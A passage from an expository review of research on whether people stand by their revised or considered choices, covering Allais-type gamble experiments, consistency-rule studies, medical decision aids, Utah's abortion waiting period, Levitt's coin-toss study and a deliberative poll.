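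Breig and Feldman also used the pilot to check whether the revisions were improvements. They estimated each person's willingness to take risks from that person's choices, then calculated how close the choices came to the best available for someone with that attitude. When they estimated the attitude from the revised choices, revising brought people 2.3 percentage points closer to the best, which is unsurprising because the revised choices had set the standard. But revising also brought people 1 point closer when the standard came from their original choices, as one would expect if people had kept roughly the same attitude to risk and followed it more accurately. A gain of 1 point in a small pilot is weak evidence, though, and Breig and Feldman did not plan to ask participants which version they thought should stand.

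Participants were also less likely to revise choices they had made later in the session, which may mean they had become better at choosing. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) recommends asking people to make the same choices repeatedly, as a cheap way to measure their attitudes to risk more accurately. People can learn from repetition even without feedback. But they also get tired, so they may choose less carefully the fifth time than the third.

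### Whether people restrict others less after a day's thought

The pharmacist's sister might argue with a refusal given within minutes of the offer, but accept the same refusal a week later. If people commonly respect considered choices more than quick ones, they should be less willing to restrict the considered ones. Grossmann tested this in a survey of 2,702 US adults, who set rules for someone else playing a game of risk.

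The player sees 25 boxes and decides how many to open. Each opened box is worth $20, but one of the 25 contains a "curveball", and the player loses everything if she opens it. With *n* boxes open, she keeps 20*n* dollars with probability (25 − *n*)/25, so her average winnings are:

20*n* × (25 − *n*)/25

This is highest, at about $125, if she opens 12 or 13 boxes. If she opens all 25, she is certain to win nothing.

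Each rule-maker could limit the number of boxes that the player was allowed to open. Some learned that the player would decide as soon as she had read the rules, and others that she would decide a day later. For a third group, she would decide at once but could revise her choice the next day:

| | Decides at once | Decides after a day | Decides at once, can revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average limit | 17.4 | 17.7 | 17.3 |
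| Boxes people expected the average player to open | 12.2 | 11.1 | 10.9 |
| Boxes people thought the player should open | 9.6 | 9.8 | 9.3 |

The rule-makers thought that waiting a day would make players more cautious by about one box, which would bring the average player closer to the choice the rule-makers considered right. But they did not set looser limits for players who waited. Given the size of the survey, a difference of more than about one box in the average limit is unlikely.

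A fourth group could decide whether to make the player wait. About 39% did so, and they set almost the same limit as those who let the player decide at once. In this group, 78% imposed a limit, a wait or both, whereas 68% of those who could only set a limit set one. The rule-makers therefore used waiting periods in addition to limits rather than instead of them, so a law that adds only a waiting period may not satisfy people who want stricter rules.

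This does not quite show that people have no extra respect for considered choices. The limits were far above the number of boxes people expected the average player to open, so the limits were probably meant for reckless players. Grossmann suggests that people see a wait as a remedy for moderate mistakes and a limit as a remedy for extreme ones. Someone with this view could respect the average player's choice more after a wait and still set the same limit. A day's thought might have made more difference if the rule-makers had been asked to approve or overrule a particular choice, such as opening 15 boxes.

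The game also relies on calculation, and Grossmann warns that the result may not apply to emotional decisions such as buying a gun. Each rule-maker knew the rule might never take effect, and adding a wait cost them nothing.

The rule-makers also predicted how happy the player would be, and their predictions did not differ significantly between immediate and delayed decisions. Only four people then played under these rules, one in each version of the game, which is far too few to learn whether players approve more of choices they make after a delay.

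## Whether people call their first choices mistakes

Crosetto and Gaudeul's petrol buyers revised their choices without anyone telling them anything was wrong. Other researchers tell people that two of their choices conflict and let them decide what to do. This applies Gilboa's test and comes close to asking people outright whether their first choices were mistakes. Nearly all these experiments use gambles, because the consistency rules for gambles are precise and people often break them.

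### The Allais problem

In May 1952, at a conference in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais gave Savage some imaginary gambles to choose between. The four gambles that Savage pictured as lottery tickets are his version of the problem. Written as chances, they are:

| | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gamble 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
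| Gamble 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Gamble 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, as Savage did at first. This pair of choices breaks his sure-thing principle, the rule that only the tickets on which two gambles differ should affect the choice between them. Anyone who follows the principle must choose 1 and 3, or 2 and 4.

The popular pair makes no sense for someone who ranks gambles by their average value, however much she values the money. Give nothing a value of 0 and $500,000 a value of 1, and call the value of $2,500,000 *x*. If she prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, then

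1 > 0.10*x* + 0.89, so *x* < 1.1

If she prefers Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, then

0.10*x* > 0.11, so *x* > 1.1

Savage regarded his switch to Gamble 3 as correcting an error. In a comment that Nielsen and Rehbeck quote, he granted that preferences are subjective and so in one sense cannot be wrong, but added that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be".

Allais thought the popular pair was reasonable, and one defence of it appeals to regret. Suppose *x* is 1.2, and that getting nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 would feel so bad that its value is −2 instead of 0. Gamble 2 is then worth 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, slightly less than Gamble 1, while Gamble 4 (0.12) is still worth more than Gamble 3 (0.11). A person with these feelings has made no mistake. But if we can add any feeling to the calculation, no pair of choices will break the rule, and the rule is no use as a guide.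 It would help to know whether people who choose the popular pair stand by it once they see the conflict.

### Giving people arguments for and against the rule

Benjamin and colleagues review early studies of this question. In 1968, MacCrimmon had business executives make choices and read arguments for and against five rules of decision theory. The executives then discussed the rules with the experimenter for about half an hour and could revise their choices. Most of their choices followed the rules either at the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried about experimenter demand, people's tendency to do what they think the researcher wants, which could easily have affected a half-hour conversation with an expert on decisions.

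In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people an Allais problem with imaginary payoffs, followed by a written argument for whichever position each person had not taken. When people chose again, breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. In a second experiment, people read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against the rule as more convincing, but most then followed the rule.

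Economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real money. People who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's case for it, and people who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Everyone then chose again. Before reading an argument, 60 people (41%) broke the principle, and afterwards 61 did. The total barely changed because 32 people switched to following the principle and 33 switched to breaking it.

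Of the 60 people who read Savage's argument, 32 (53%) came to follow the rule. Of the 87 who read Allais's argument, 31 (36%) adopted his pattern. The economists nevertheless concluded that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people switched from following the rule to Allais's pattern and only 16 switched the other way. That comparison doesn't account for more people having read Allais's argument.

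Half of those 32 had started with the reverse of Allais's pattern, which is like taking Gambles 2 and 3. They may have been easy to persuade, since nobody seems to have proposed a good reason for that pair. But Savage's argument did at least as well among people who had started with Allais's pattern. The published counts imply that there were 33 to 42 of them, so the 16 who switched made up 38% to 48% of this group. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that Allais's argument is more persuasive.

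Both arguments changed many people's choices, which makes it harder to treat the final choices as corrections. Some of the switching was probably noise, since people often answer differently when they see the same gambles again. Nobody in this experiment chose twice without reading an argument, so we can't tell how much. But noise does not explain why, among people who had followed the rule, 31 moved to Allais's pattern and only two to its reverse, when the two patterns had been about equally common at first. Those 31 people seem to have followed the argument they had just read. In a related experiment, people who read both arguments switched about as often as people who read one, so those who read one were probably not just deferring to the only advice they had.

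### Asking people which rules they want to follow

Nielsen and Rehbeck thought people might change a choice out of embarrassment if an expert told them they had broken a rule. So they asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted before giving them any gambles. The researchers explained six rules using coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. For each rule, people decided whether to have a choice made according to the rule or to make it themselves, and any of these decisions could determine their pay.

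On average, about 85% of people let a rule choose for them. To test whether people would accept any rule that looked official, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered control rules, each the opposite of a real one. Under one control rule, if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should choose C over A. Only about 10% of people wanted a control rule.

Everyone then chose between gambles that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules with them. Wanting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. On a later screen, people saw each rule they had selected next to the choices that broke it, and responded as follows:

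| | Conflicts with a real rule (468) | Conflicts with a control rule (124) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken choices and the 13% as mistaken views about the rules. The 20% in the other column is a rough estimate of how often people change a choice just to follow a rule on the screen, but few people had selected control rules, and those who did may have been unusually confused or obliging.

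The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Tiredness probably explains some of them. In a version where people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last. But someone can approve of a rule in general and still make an exception to it. Gilboa and two colleagues argue that such a person need not give up either the rule or the choice.

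Nielsen and Rehbeck then tested the independence rule on 500 people online. Under this rule, if you prefer one gamble to another, you should still prefer it when both are mixed with the same third gamble. When people's choices conflicted with the rule, they changed them to fit it 31% of the time, and they changed choices to fit the opposite rule at the same rate. So for this rule, changing a choice is poor evidence that someone thinks the first choice was wrong.

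People who did badly on puzzles with tempting wrong answers were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%), while people who did well were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). If people changed their choices simply because they were thinking more clearly, we might expect the opposite. One participant said that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and that they had switched them all to follow the rule. Someone who does this may be using the rule to settle a question they had left unsettled, rather than correcting a mistake.

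### Which rules people correct themselves to follow

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory results one rule at a time. Nielsen and Rehbeck's figures vary greatly from rule to rule:

| Rule | Conflicts in which people changed their choices to fit it | Conflicts in which people changed their choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant options: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% of 63 | 14% of 42 |
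| Transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, prefer A to C | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Repetition: make the same choice each time | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
| Branch independence: ignore a prize that both gambles offer with the same chance | 55% of 22 | 25% of 8 |
| Independence: ignore a third gamble mixed equally into both | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Dominance: take the gamble with the better chances | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |

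The original analysis gave extra weight to people with many conflicts and to rules with many questions. Bayle and colleagues adjusted for this and found only two rules, irrelevant options and transitivity, for which people corrected themselves reliably more often than for the rule's opposite.

That does not mean people endorse their violations of the other four. They changed their choices in 79% of the conflicts over repetition, the highest rate of all. The comparison is inconclusive mainly because there were only seven conflicts with the opposite rule. The evidence on branch independence, which is very close to Savage's sure-thing principle, is also limited because the experiment included only one test of it. The results for independence and dominance are more worrying for Nielsen and Rehbeck, since people left most of their choices unchanged despite having said they wanted these rules.

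Bayle and colleagues suggest that people reject independence, as Slovic and Tversky's results implied. They also suggest that rules involving mixtures of gambles are so complicated that people don't see they have broken them, even with an explanation on the screen. Only the first would mean that people endorse their choices, because someone who doesn't understand the explanation hasn't judged the conflict. Confusion seems the more likely reason people break dominance, since about 90% of them wanted that rule and few would knowingly take worse chances of winning the same prizes.

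In March 2025, Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment on the irrelevant-options rule with 451 Americans. People corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The difference is statistically reliable, but people still left most of their violations of the rule uncorrected. In this experiment, 51% of participants wanted the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the original laboratory experiment, so many may not have been paying close attention.

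### Whether people break rules on purpose

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* reports an experiment at the University of Bonn in which people seemed to stand by most of their violations. The researchers thought Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the rules look too attractive by presenting them beside absurd ones, and had given people no reason to break them. They therefore left out the control rules, called the real ones "choice assistants", and used gambles in which someone might break a rule to avoid regret. In one of these, a number from 1 to 100 determined the payment:

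| | 18 of the numbers | 20 of the numbers | 42 of the numbers | 20 of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is the better choice by dominance. Yet someone might choose the second to avoid regret, because if she took the first and one of the last 20 numbers came up, she would get nothing and know that the second would have paid €30.

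The researchers showed people all their choices relating to a rule, including those that followed it, and let everyone revise, whether or not they had wanted the rule. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up not wanting the rule and still breaking it.

The main analysis covered 948 cases, one for each of 237 students on each of four rules. In 59% of cases, the student never broke the rule. Another 25% were clearly intentional violations or clearly mistakes, and about 70% of these were intentional. The other 16% were hard to interpret.

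When the researchers classified people instead of cases, they found that 26 of the 237 students never broke a rule, 26 treated all their violations as mistakes, and 55 stood by all of theirs. The paper reports that 52% of people violate rules intentionally, but this counts only the people who could be classified. The share of all students is 23%, because more than half fit none of these groups.

### Why the experiments disagree

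The Bonn researchers also checked how far their results depended on whom they counted and how they displayed the gambles. The table gives the percentage of clear violations that they classed as intentional:

| | Everyone | Only people who wanted the rule at first | Everyone in a separate group with a simpler display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% | No violations |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% | 83% |
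| Repetition | 75% | 45% | 71% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% | 87% |

The share of rule-breaking that is intentional depends most on whom the researchers count. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider their choices only if they had selected the rule. This leaves out people who rejected the rule from the start, who are the most likely to break it on purpose. Counting only people who had selected the rule lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for every rule.

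Counting everyone introduces the opposite problem, because people can decline a rule without rejecting it. They had to choose between letting the rule decide and deciding for themselves. Someone who likes making her own choices might decline the rule because she expects her choices to follow it anyway. If she then breaks it without understanding how, and clicks through the revision screens because she is tired, the researchers will class her violation as intentional. If someone who wanted the rule clicks through in the same way, they will class her violation as unclear. Leaving choices unrevised can therefore get a violation classed as intentional, but never as a mistake.

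This could have affected many cases, since people kept their first view of a rule about 90% of the time. The best evidence of real rejection comes from people who wanted a rule, saw what it required, and then dropped it while keeping their choices. People did this in about 29% of the intentional cases.

The display seems to matter less for whether people stand by their violations. One group of 112 students saw only each gamble's prizes and their chances, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. Their display did not indicate which numbers would pay more under the other gamble. For the three rules other than dominance, the share of violations that were intentional was similar to that among the other students. But nobody in this group broke dominance, whereas 52% of the other students did so at least once. The simpler display made it easy to see which gamble was better and also removed the reason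 for regret, so we cannot tell whether the other students broke dominance because they were confused or because they wanted to avoid regret.

The Bonn experiment left out the control rules, which may explain why people there were less keen on the rules than people in Ohio. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's Ohio experiment, between 82% and 90% of people wanted each rule. In Bonn, 83% wanted dominance, but only 40% wanted branch independence. But the Bonn researchers also changed how they described the rules, so they cannot attribute the difference to the missing control rules. Without control rules, their experiment also cannot show how often people would have changed their choices to fit a bad rule.

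The experiments differ in who supplies the argument for changing a choice. In Ohio, people saw a conflict between their choice and a rule they had selected themselves, while in Osnabrück they read an argument that the experimenters attributed to economists. Letting people select the rule reduces the pressure to defer to experts, but may increase the pressure to look consistent. An argument about the actual gambles may be easier to understand than a rule about coloured circles. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods using the same gambles and the same kind of participants.

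### What people say about the choices they revise

Benjamin and colleagues asked people more directly whether they had made a mistake. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and presented the same investments in up to seven ways. If a student's answers to two versions differed, the researchers asked by computer whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices, or whether the choices should be the same. They report most of their results for the 237 students who also came to a second session two to four weeks later.

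These students changed an answer to make the pair match in 46% of conflicts. The researchers also asked about some pairs that already matched, and students changed those only 2% of the time, so asking people to reconsider did not by itself make them change their answers. This comparison is a weak check on experimenter demand, though, because a student who thought the researchers wanted matching answers would also change pairs that differed and leave matching pairs alone.

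When students changed an answer, many of them gave a reason from a list. In 46% of these cases, they chose "I made a mistake when I first chose". In another 38%, they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". In about 9%, they said that some of the options were equally good, and in around 1%, they said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted.

Benjamin and colleagues count the first two answers as support for the consistency rules, because they think students who gave the second answer had come to better understand their preferences. But that answer fits at least as well with the view that people form preferences while they deliberate. If we count only students who said they had made a mistake, and assume that those who gave reasons were typical, students called their first choice a mistake in roughly a fifth of all conflicts (0.46 × 0.46 = 0.21).

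The students who kept differing answers mostly had an explanation too. In 57% of these cases, they said the two situations were different enough to justify different choices, and in 25% they said some of the options were equally good. Students broke one rule at an especially steady rate, in about 14% of possible cases at both the start and the end of the study. The rule says that turning down a safe investment should not affect how much risk you take later. Some of the students who broke it may care about what they have given up.

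Circular preferences like the pharmacist's were different. Before making any choices, students read about a game-show winner who preferred the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half said they could imagine feeling that way about something. But when the computer found circles in their own choices and offered them the chance to rank the options, they did so 73% of the time. When they refused, they most often said they didn't know what they preferred (46% of refusals), and only 15% of the time said the options were all equally good.

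This suggests that few people would defend a circle as the pharmacist might, by saying that pay, colleagues and hours are different considerations. However, the investments differed only in how much they paid and how likely they were to pay it. Ranking the options also removes any circle automatically, so a student could remove one without deciding which of her earlier choices had been wrong.

The revised choices were somewhat riskier on average, but Benjamin and colleagues think reconsidering probably hadn't made students more willing to take risks. They fitted a model in which each student has an underlying attitude to risk but sometimes makes errors in expressing it. The average attitude did not change detectably, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. Most students had been fairly willing to take risks from the start, so when they made fewer errors, they made fewer cautious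 choices. This conclusion depends on the model, which assumes that the students' real preferences follow the rules.

### Choosing again a few weeks later

At the second session, the students went through the whole procedure again, usually with different sums of money. The computer had checked for circles in three sets of their choices each time, so the most that anyone could have was three:

| | First choices | After reconsidering |
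|---|---|---|
| Average number of circles, first session | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average number of circles, second session | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Most of the improvement had disappeared by the start of the second session, so correcting their choices once did little to keep the students from making circular choices a few weeks later. They hadn't necessarily changed their minds about the corrections, because people who have corrected a mistake in one calculation can make the same mistake in the next. The students also removed most of the new circles when they had the chance.

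The second session also helps show whether students were only making their answers match. If they were, they might have settled on one set of choices in the first session and a different set in the second. Their first choices agreed across the two sessions 68% of the time, and their final choices 72% of the time. Among students who saw the same sums both times, the figures were 72% and 78%. The gains are small, but they suggest that reconsidering brought some students closer to preferences that lasted at least a few weeks.

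Agreement between two sets of considered choices doesn't establish endorsement, since the same questions and the same pressure to be consistent could produce similar answers twice. Benjamin and colleagues could have tested endorsement by showing the returning students both their original and their revised answers from the first session and asking which should stand. The retirement investments were imaginary, and in the experiments with real gambles, people revised their choices before they knew what they had won. Suppose the pharmacist's friend points out her circular preferences over the phone, and she drops her preference for teaching before they hang up. These experiments give some reason to expect that she would call that preference a mistake that evening, but no participant had to live with a revised choice for a year.

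## Whether people approve of considered decisions months or years later

Patients have to live with their medical choices, and researchers have often asked them about those choices weeks or months later. Much of this evidence comes from trials of decision aids, which are leaflets, videos, websites or group sessions that help patients compare their options.

### What decision aids change

Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, has reviewed these aids several times since 2003. The latest edition, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 trials in which 107,698 people faced 71 different decisions, such as whether to have a joint replaced. The comparison groups received usual care, which could mean general information or nothing at all:

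| | Effect of a decision aid | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 25,492 |
| Share with an accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as high | 7,796 |
| Share who left the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as high | 4,348 |
| Share whose choice matched their informed values | 1.75 times as high | 9,377 |
| Later regret, out of 100 | 1.2 points lower | 3,707 |

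The difference in regret could easily be due to chance, and the true effect probably lies between a fall of 3.1 points and a rise of 0.6. Regret is the measure of endorsement here, and researchers usually assess it with a five-item scale. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* describes the scale in a review of how cancer patients decide about preserving their fertility. Patients say, for example, whether they made the right decision and whether they would make it again. Like Levitt's questions, these items come close to a direct judgement of the choice.

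Only 22 of the 209 trials, with about 3% of all participants, contributed to the regret figure. A pooled figure also doesn't show how many patients each trial lost before researchers asked about regret. Patients who are unhappy with a treatment may be more or less willing than others to fill in a questionnaire about it.

The large rise in matching choices is less impressive than it looks, because most of these trials counted a choice as a match only if the patient also knew enough about the options. Suppose 70 of 100 patients choose in line with what matters to them, with or without an aid. If 24 of those 70 know enough to count without an aid and 42 do with one, the aid makes the share of matching choices 1.75 times as high, although nobody has chosen differently.

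*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviews 43 trials of the exercises in decision aids that help people work out what they care about. Some exercises have patients list pros and cons, while others have them rank the features of each treatment or divide a budget of points among them. Most of the trials compared people who did an exercise with people who did none or were simply encouraged to think about what mattered. In the 11 studies with suitable data, the exercises reduced the share of people whose choice clashed with their stated values by 4 percentage points. People who did the exercises also felt slightly less torn about the decision. But only 22 of the 43 trials clearly involved decisions that people were really facing. In several others, healthy adults imagined that they had colon cancer.

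The exercises that produced the best match used multicriteria decision analysis. The patient rates how much each feature matters, and a computer calculates which treatment fits those ratings best. If she then takes the recommended treatment, her choice will match her ratings even if she rated the features badly, as Wilson and Schooler's students may have done with their psychology courses. A match between a choice and a set of ratings is therefore weak evidence that the person will stand behind the choice. Shepherd argues more generally that efforts to clarify people's values depend on a person's true values and on what makes a decision good, neither of which anyone can measure.

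Decision aids often have little effect on what people choose. An earlier edition of the Cochrane review found that they made people about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, a result of borderline statistical significance, and 12% less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer. But a separate review of 19 trials with more than 12,700 men found no effect on whether men had the test, according to AusDoc's *Prostate cancer decision aids ‘make no difference’*.

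One trial in Witteman and colleagues' review, of 894 women with heavy menstrual bleeding, helps separate the effect of information from the effect of thinking about one's values. Information alone did not affect which treatment the women chose. When they also talked through what mattered to them, fewer had a more invasive treatment, and they were more satisfied afterwards. They may have been more satisfied because they approved of their choices, but doctors also reported more unusually long consultations in that group, and the women may have been pleased to have a doctor who listened, whichever treatment they had.

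### Why choices that fit people's values may not reduce regret

A small change in choices can produce only a very small change in average regret. If an exercise leads 4 more patients in every 100 to choose a treatment that fits their values, and each of those four has a regret score 20 points lower as a result, average regret falls by 0.8 points. The Cochrane result is compatible with a fall of that size. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The actual trials are far smaller. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids* combined three trials on breast reconstruction after mastectomy, and the estimated effect on regret still ranged from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 3.

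Luck also affects regret. Suppose a man with early prostate cancer cares most about living as long as possible, so he has surgery and is left incontinent. He may regret the operation even though it best fitted his values. Another man might choose carelessly, recover well and regret nothing. A decision aid can make patients less likely to regret how they decided, but it can't prevent regret about a bad outcome.

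Aids might even increase regret in some patients, if Carmon and colleagues are right that people grow attached to options they dwell on. But if patients rationalise, coming to approve of whatever they chose, regret will be low in both groups and the trials will find little difference between them.

Patients may also not notice that their choice suits them better. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues, 2024) tested an exercise that brought people's choices closer to their values. Yet the people who used it did not feel clearer about their values or less torn about the decision.

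Individual trials that measured regret had mixed results. In a trial with 743 prostate cancer patients, a values exercise reduced regret and made patients more satisfied with their decision. A similar exercise neither reduced regret nor increased satisfaction in a trial with 374 women with abnormal uterine bleeding. In a third trial, 710 pregnant women decided which prenatal tests to have. Those who did a values exercise knew more, made better-informed choices and had fewer invasive tests, but regretted their decisions about as much as the others did.

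The trials are good evidence that people can learn a lot about a decision without regretting it more. They are much weaker evidence on whether patients whose choices changed approve of the new choice more than they would have approved of their first one, because few choices changed and the averages include all patients, not just those whose choices changed.

### A three-day wait for an abortion

Unlike a decision aid, which supplies facts and a method for weighing them, a compulsory waiting period mainly gives people time. Utah's law also provided information. From May 2012, women there had to attend an information visit in person and then wait at least 72 hours before they could have an abortion.

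Roberts, Turok and Belusa (2016), in *Utah's 72‐Hour Waiting Period for Abortion*, surveyed 500 women at the start of this visit and reached 309 of them by phone three weeks later. Of these, 86% had had an abortion, 8% were no longer seeking one, 3% had miscarried or found that they had not been pregnant, and 2% were still seeking an abortion. One woman was still deciding, and the wait had pushed another past her clinic's gestational limit for abortion.

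The 8% overstates how many women changed their minds. Including the last two women, 27 were no longer seeking an abortion, were undecided, or could not have one at their clinic because of the wait. At the first visit, 11 of the 27 had said they would prefer to have the baby. That leaves at most 16 women, or 5% of those the researchers reached, who moved away from the preference they first stated. Nine of those 16 had already been in some doubt.

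The researchers measured doubt with a 100-point scale of decisional conflict, on which people say, for example, whether they feel sure about what to choose. The average score was 15, which is low, so most of the women who were given extra time had already made up their minds. With each extra point at the first visit, the odds of still being pregnant three weeks later were 6% higher, so a woman who scored 40 had about four times the odds of a woman who scored 15.

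Everyone in the study had to wait for an abortion, so there is no comparison group. Some women would not have had one even without the wait. Roberts and colleagues cite earlier research in places with no wait, or a wait of about two hours, where 2% to 7% of women who came for an abortion did not have one. The reasons included miscarriages, legal or medical limits, and changes of mind. The Utah visit may also have attracted more women who were only exploring their options.

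Not all the women who continued their pregnancies did so because they had reconsidered. Appointments were scarce, and women who had an abortion had waited about eight days on average. Among the 34 women who were still pregnant, 24 said they had changed their minds, but 16 gave the cost of the procedure as a reason. One woman changed her decision because the delay meant having a later abortion. She said that by the time she had found the money, childcare and transport, she was 13 weeks pregnant and no longer comfortable with an abortion.

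In a second paper on the same women, *Do 72-Hour Waiting Periods and Two-Visit Requirements for Abortion Affect Women's Certainty?*, Roberts, Belusa and Turok (2017) reported that waiting did not change how certain 74% of them felt, while 17% became more certain and 8% less certain. Among women with high conflict at the start, a third became less certain, compared with 4% of those with low conflict. One woman said the extra time "made me question it more and more".

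The visit affected more women's certainty than the wait did. Something at the visit made 29% of women more certain and 5% less certain, and another 4% said it did both. Women often mentioned learning what the procedure involved, or finding that the staff were kind. For this decision, new information and reassurance seem to have mattered more than time. But the women recalled their certainty three weeks later, when most had already had an abortion, and they may have remembered being surer than they were.

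Neither paper measures whether people later approved of their decisions. Roberts and colleagues did not ask whether women thought they had made the right choice, and their three-week follow-up would have been too soon for the women who were still pregnant. State representative Steve Eliason, who sponsored the law, told the public broadcaster KQED that a wait is worthwhile even if it helps only a handful of people. To judge that argument, we would need to know how the few women who changed course felt a year or more later, and how similar women who had not had to wait felt. Roberts and colleagues consider the law an unnecessary burden, partly because clinics already encourage women who are unsure to take more time.

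### Letting a coin end the hesitation

Unlike people who must wait, the visitors to Levitt's website had already thought about a decision and couldn't settle it. Because a coin toss randomly assigned some to make a change and others to keep things as they were for at least two months, the two groups can be compared fairly.

Levitt's main measure of approval was happiness. Changes prompted by the coin toss had hardly affected happiness at two months, but by six months they had raised it by an estimated 0.48 points on the ten-point scale. The whole gain came from major decisions, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, where the estimated effect was about one standard deviation. For minor decisions, such as whether to splurge or go on a diet, the effect was slightly negative and could have been due to chance. In the published version, Levitt also reports that people whose coin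 toss came up in favor of a major change were more satisfied with their decisions.

This is surprising because someone who can't decide between two options should, on average, do about equally well with either. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release from Oxford University Press, he recommends that people who can't decide choose the option that involves a change.

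The experiment also suggests that some people who hesitated would have made the change anyway, and that the coin only brought it forward. Before the toss, everyone estimated how likely they were to make the change within two months. Of those who said they were certain to do it, about 80% had done so two months later if the coin came up for the change, but fewer than half if it came up against. Across all visitors, people had made fewer changes by two months than they had predicted. By six months this shortfall had disappeared, and the gap between people whose coin came up for the change and those whose coin came up against it had narrowed a little, from 25 to 21 percentage points.

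These results don't show that thinking longer leads to worse choices. Levitt did not assign anyone to think for more or less time, and both groups had thought equally long, on average, when the coin landed. More plausibly, people who can't decide tend to stay where they are, and for some major decisions this leaves them less happy six months later. Without a deadline, the pharmacist might spend months considering the job and remain at the hospital without ever having decided to. She avoids this problem because she has to answer by the end of the week.

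Levitt sees a problem with the idea that his participants had simply waited too long to make a change. If a change was overdue, people should have felt much better soon after making it, but there was no clear gain at two months. Perhaps a new job or the end of a relationship is hard at first. The six-month result may also be partly noise, since the estimates for most individual questions are very imprecise.

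Many participants also didn't complete the follow-up surveys. Levitt had 22,511 usable coin tosses but received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six. About 30% of participants had named a friend or relative who could report on what they did, so he could check whether those who followed the coin were more likely to respond. For major decisions, 86% of participants completed the two-month survey when the friend or relative said they had followed the coin, compared with 80% when that person said they had gone against it.

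This difference exaggerates the coin's apparent effect on people's choices. Suppose the coin had no influence, and half of the participants did what it said by chance. With those response rates, about 52% of the people who replied would have followed the coin, which would look like a shift of nearly 4 percentage points. The actual figure for major decisions was 56%, a shift of about 12 points, so selective replies could account for up to a third of the shift. They probably don't explain the gain in happiness, because they would tend to pull Levitt's estimate towards the simple difference in happiness between people who changed and people who did not, and his estimate for major decisions at six months was larger than that difference.

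The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many followed Levitt's podcast and blog. They were also willing to let a coin help make decisions such as whether to leave a partner. People willing to do that may be unusually bad at making changes on their own, and so might gain more from a push than most.

### Opinions after a weekend of group deliberation

Political opinions are useful for studying whether people revert to their earlier views, because researchers can ask the same question before someone deliberates, straight afterwards and a year later. The poster study lacked these repeated measurements. The evidence is indirect, though, because in group deliberation other people supply arguments and perhaps exert social pressure.

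In September 2019, 523 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas for America in One Room. They read briefing papers, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A comparison group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions but did not attend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) examines how opinions changed over the weekend, and *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) follows people until after the 2020 election.

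Republicans and Democrats had been sharply divided on 26 of the proposals. By the end of the weekend, they had moved significantly closer together on 20 of them. Some changes reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the strictest immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The comparison group hardly moved, so these changes can't be explained by the tendency of people who give extreme answers to give milder ones when simply asked again.

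Most of the change did not last. The researchers averaged each person's answers to the 26 proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. Ten months later, participants' scores had moved much of the way back towards where they started. The remaining difference from their original scores largely disappeared when the researchers compared participants with people who had not attended.

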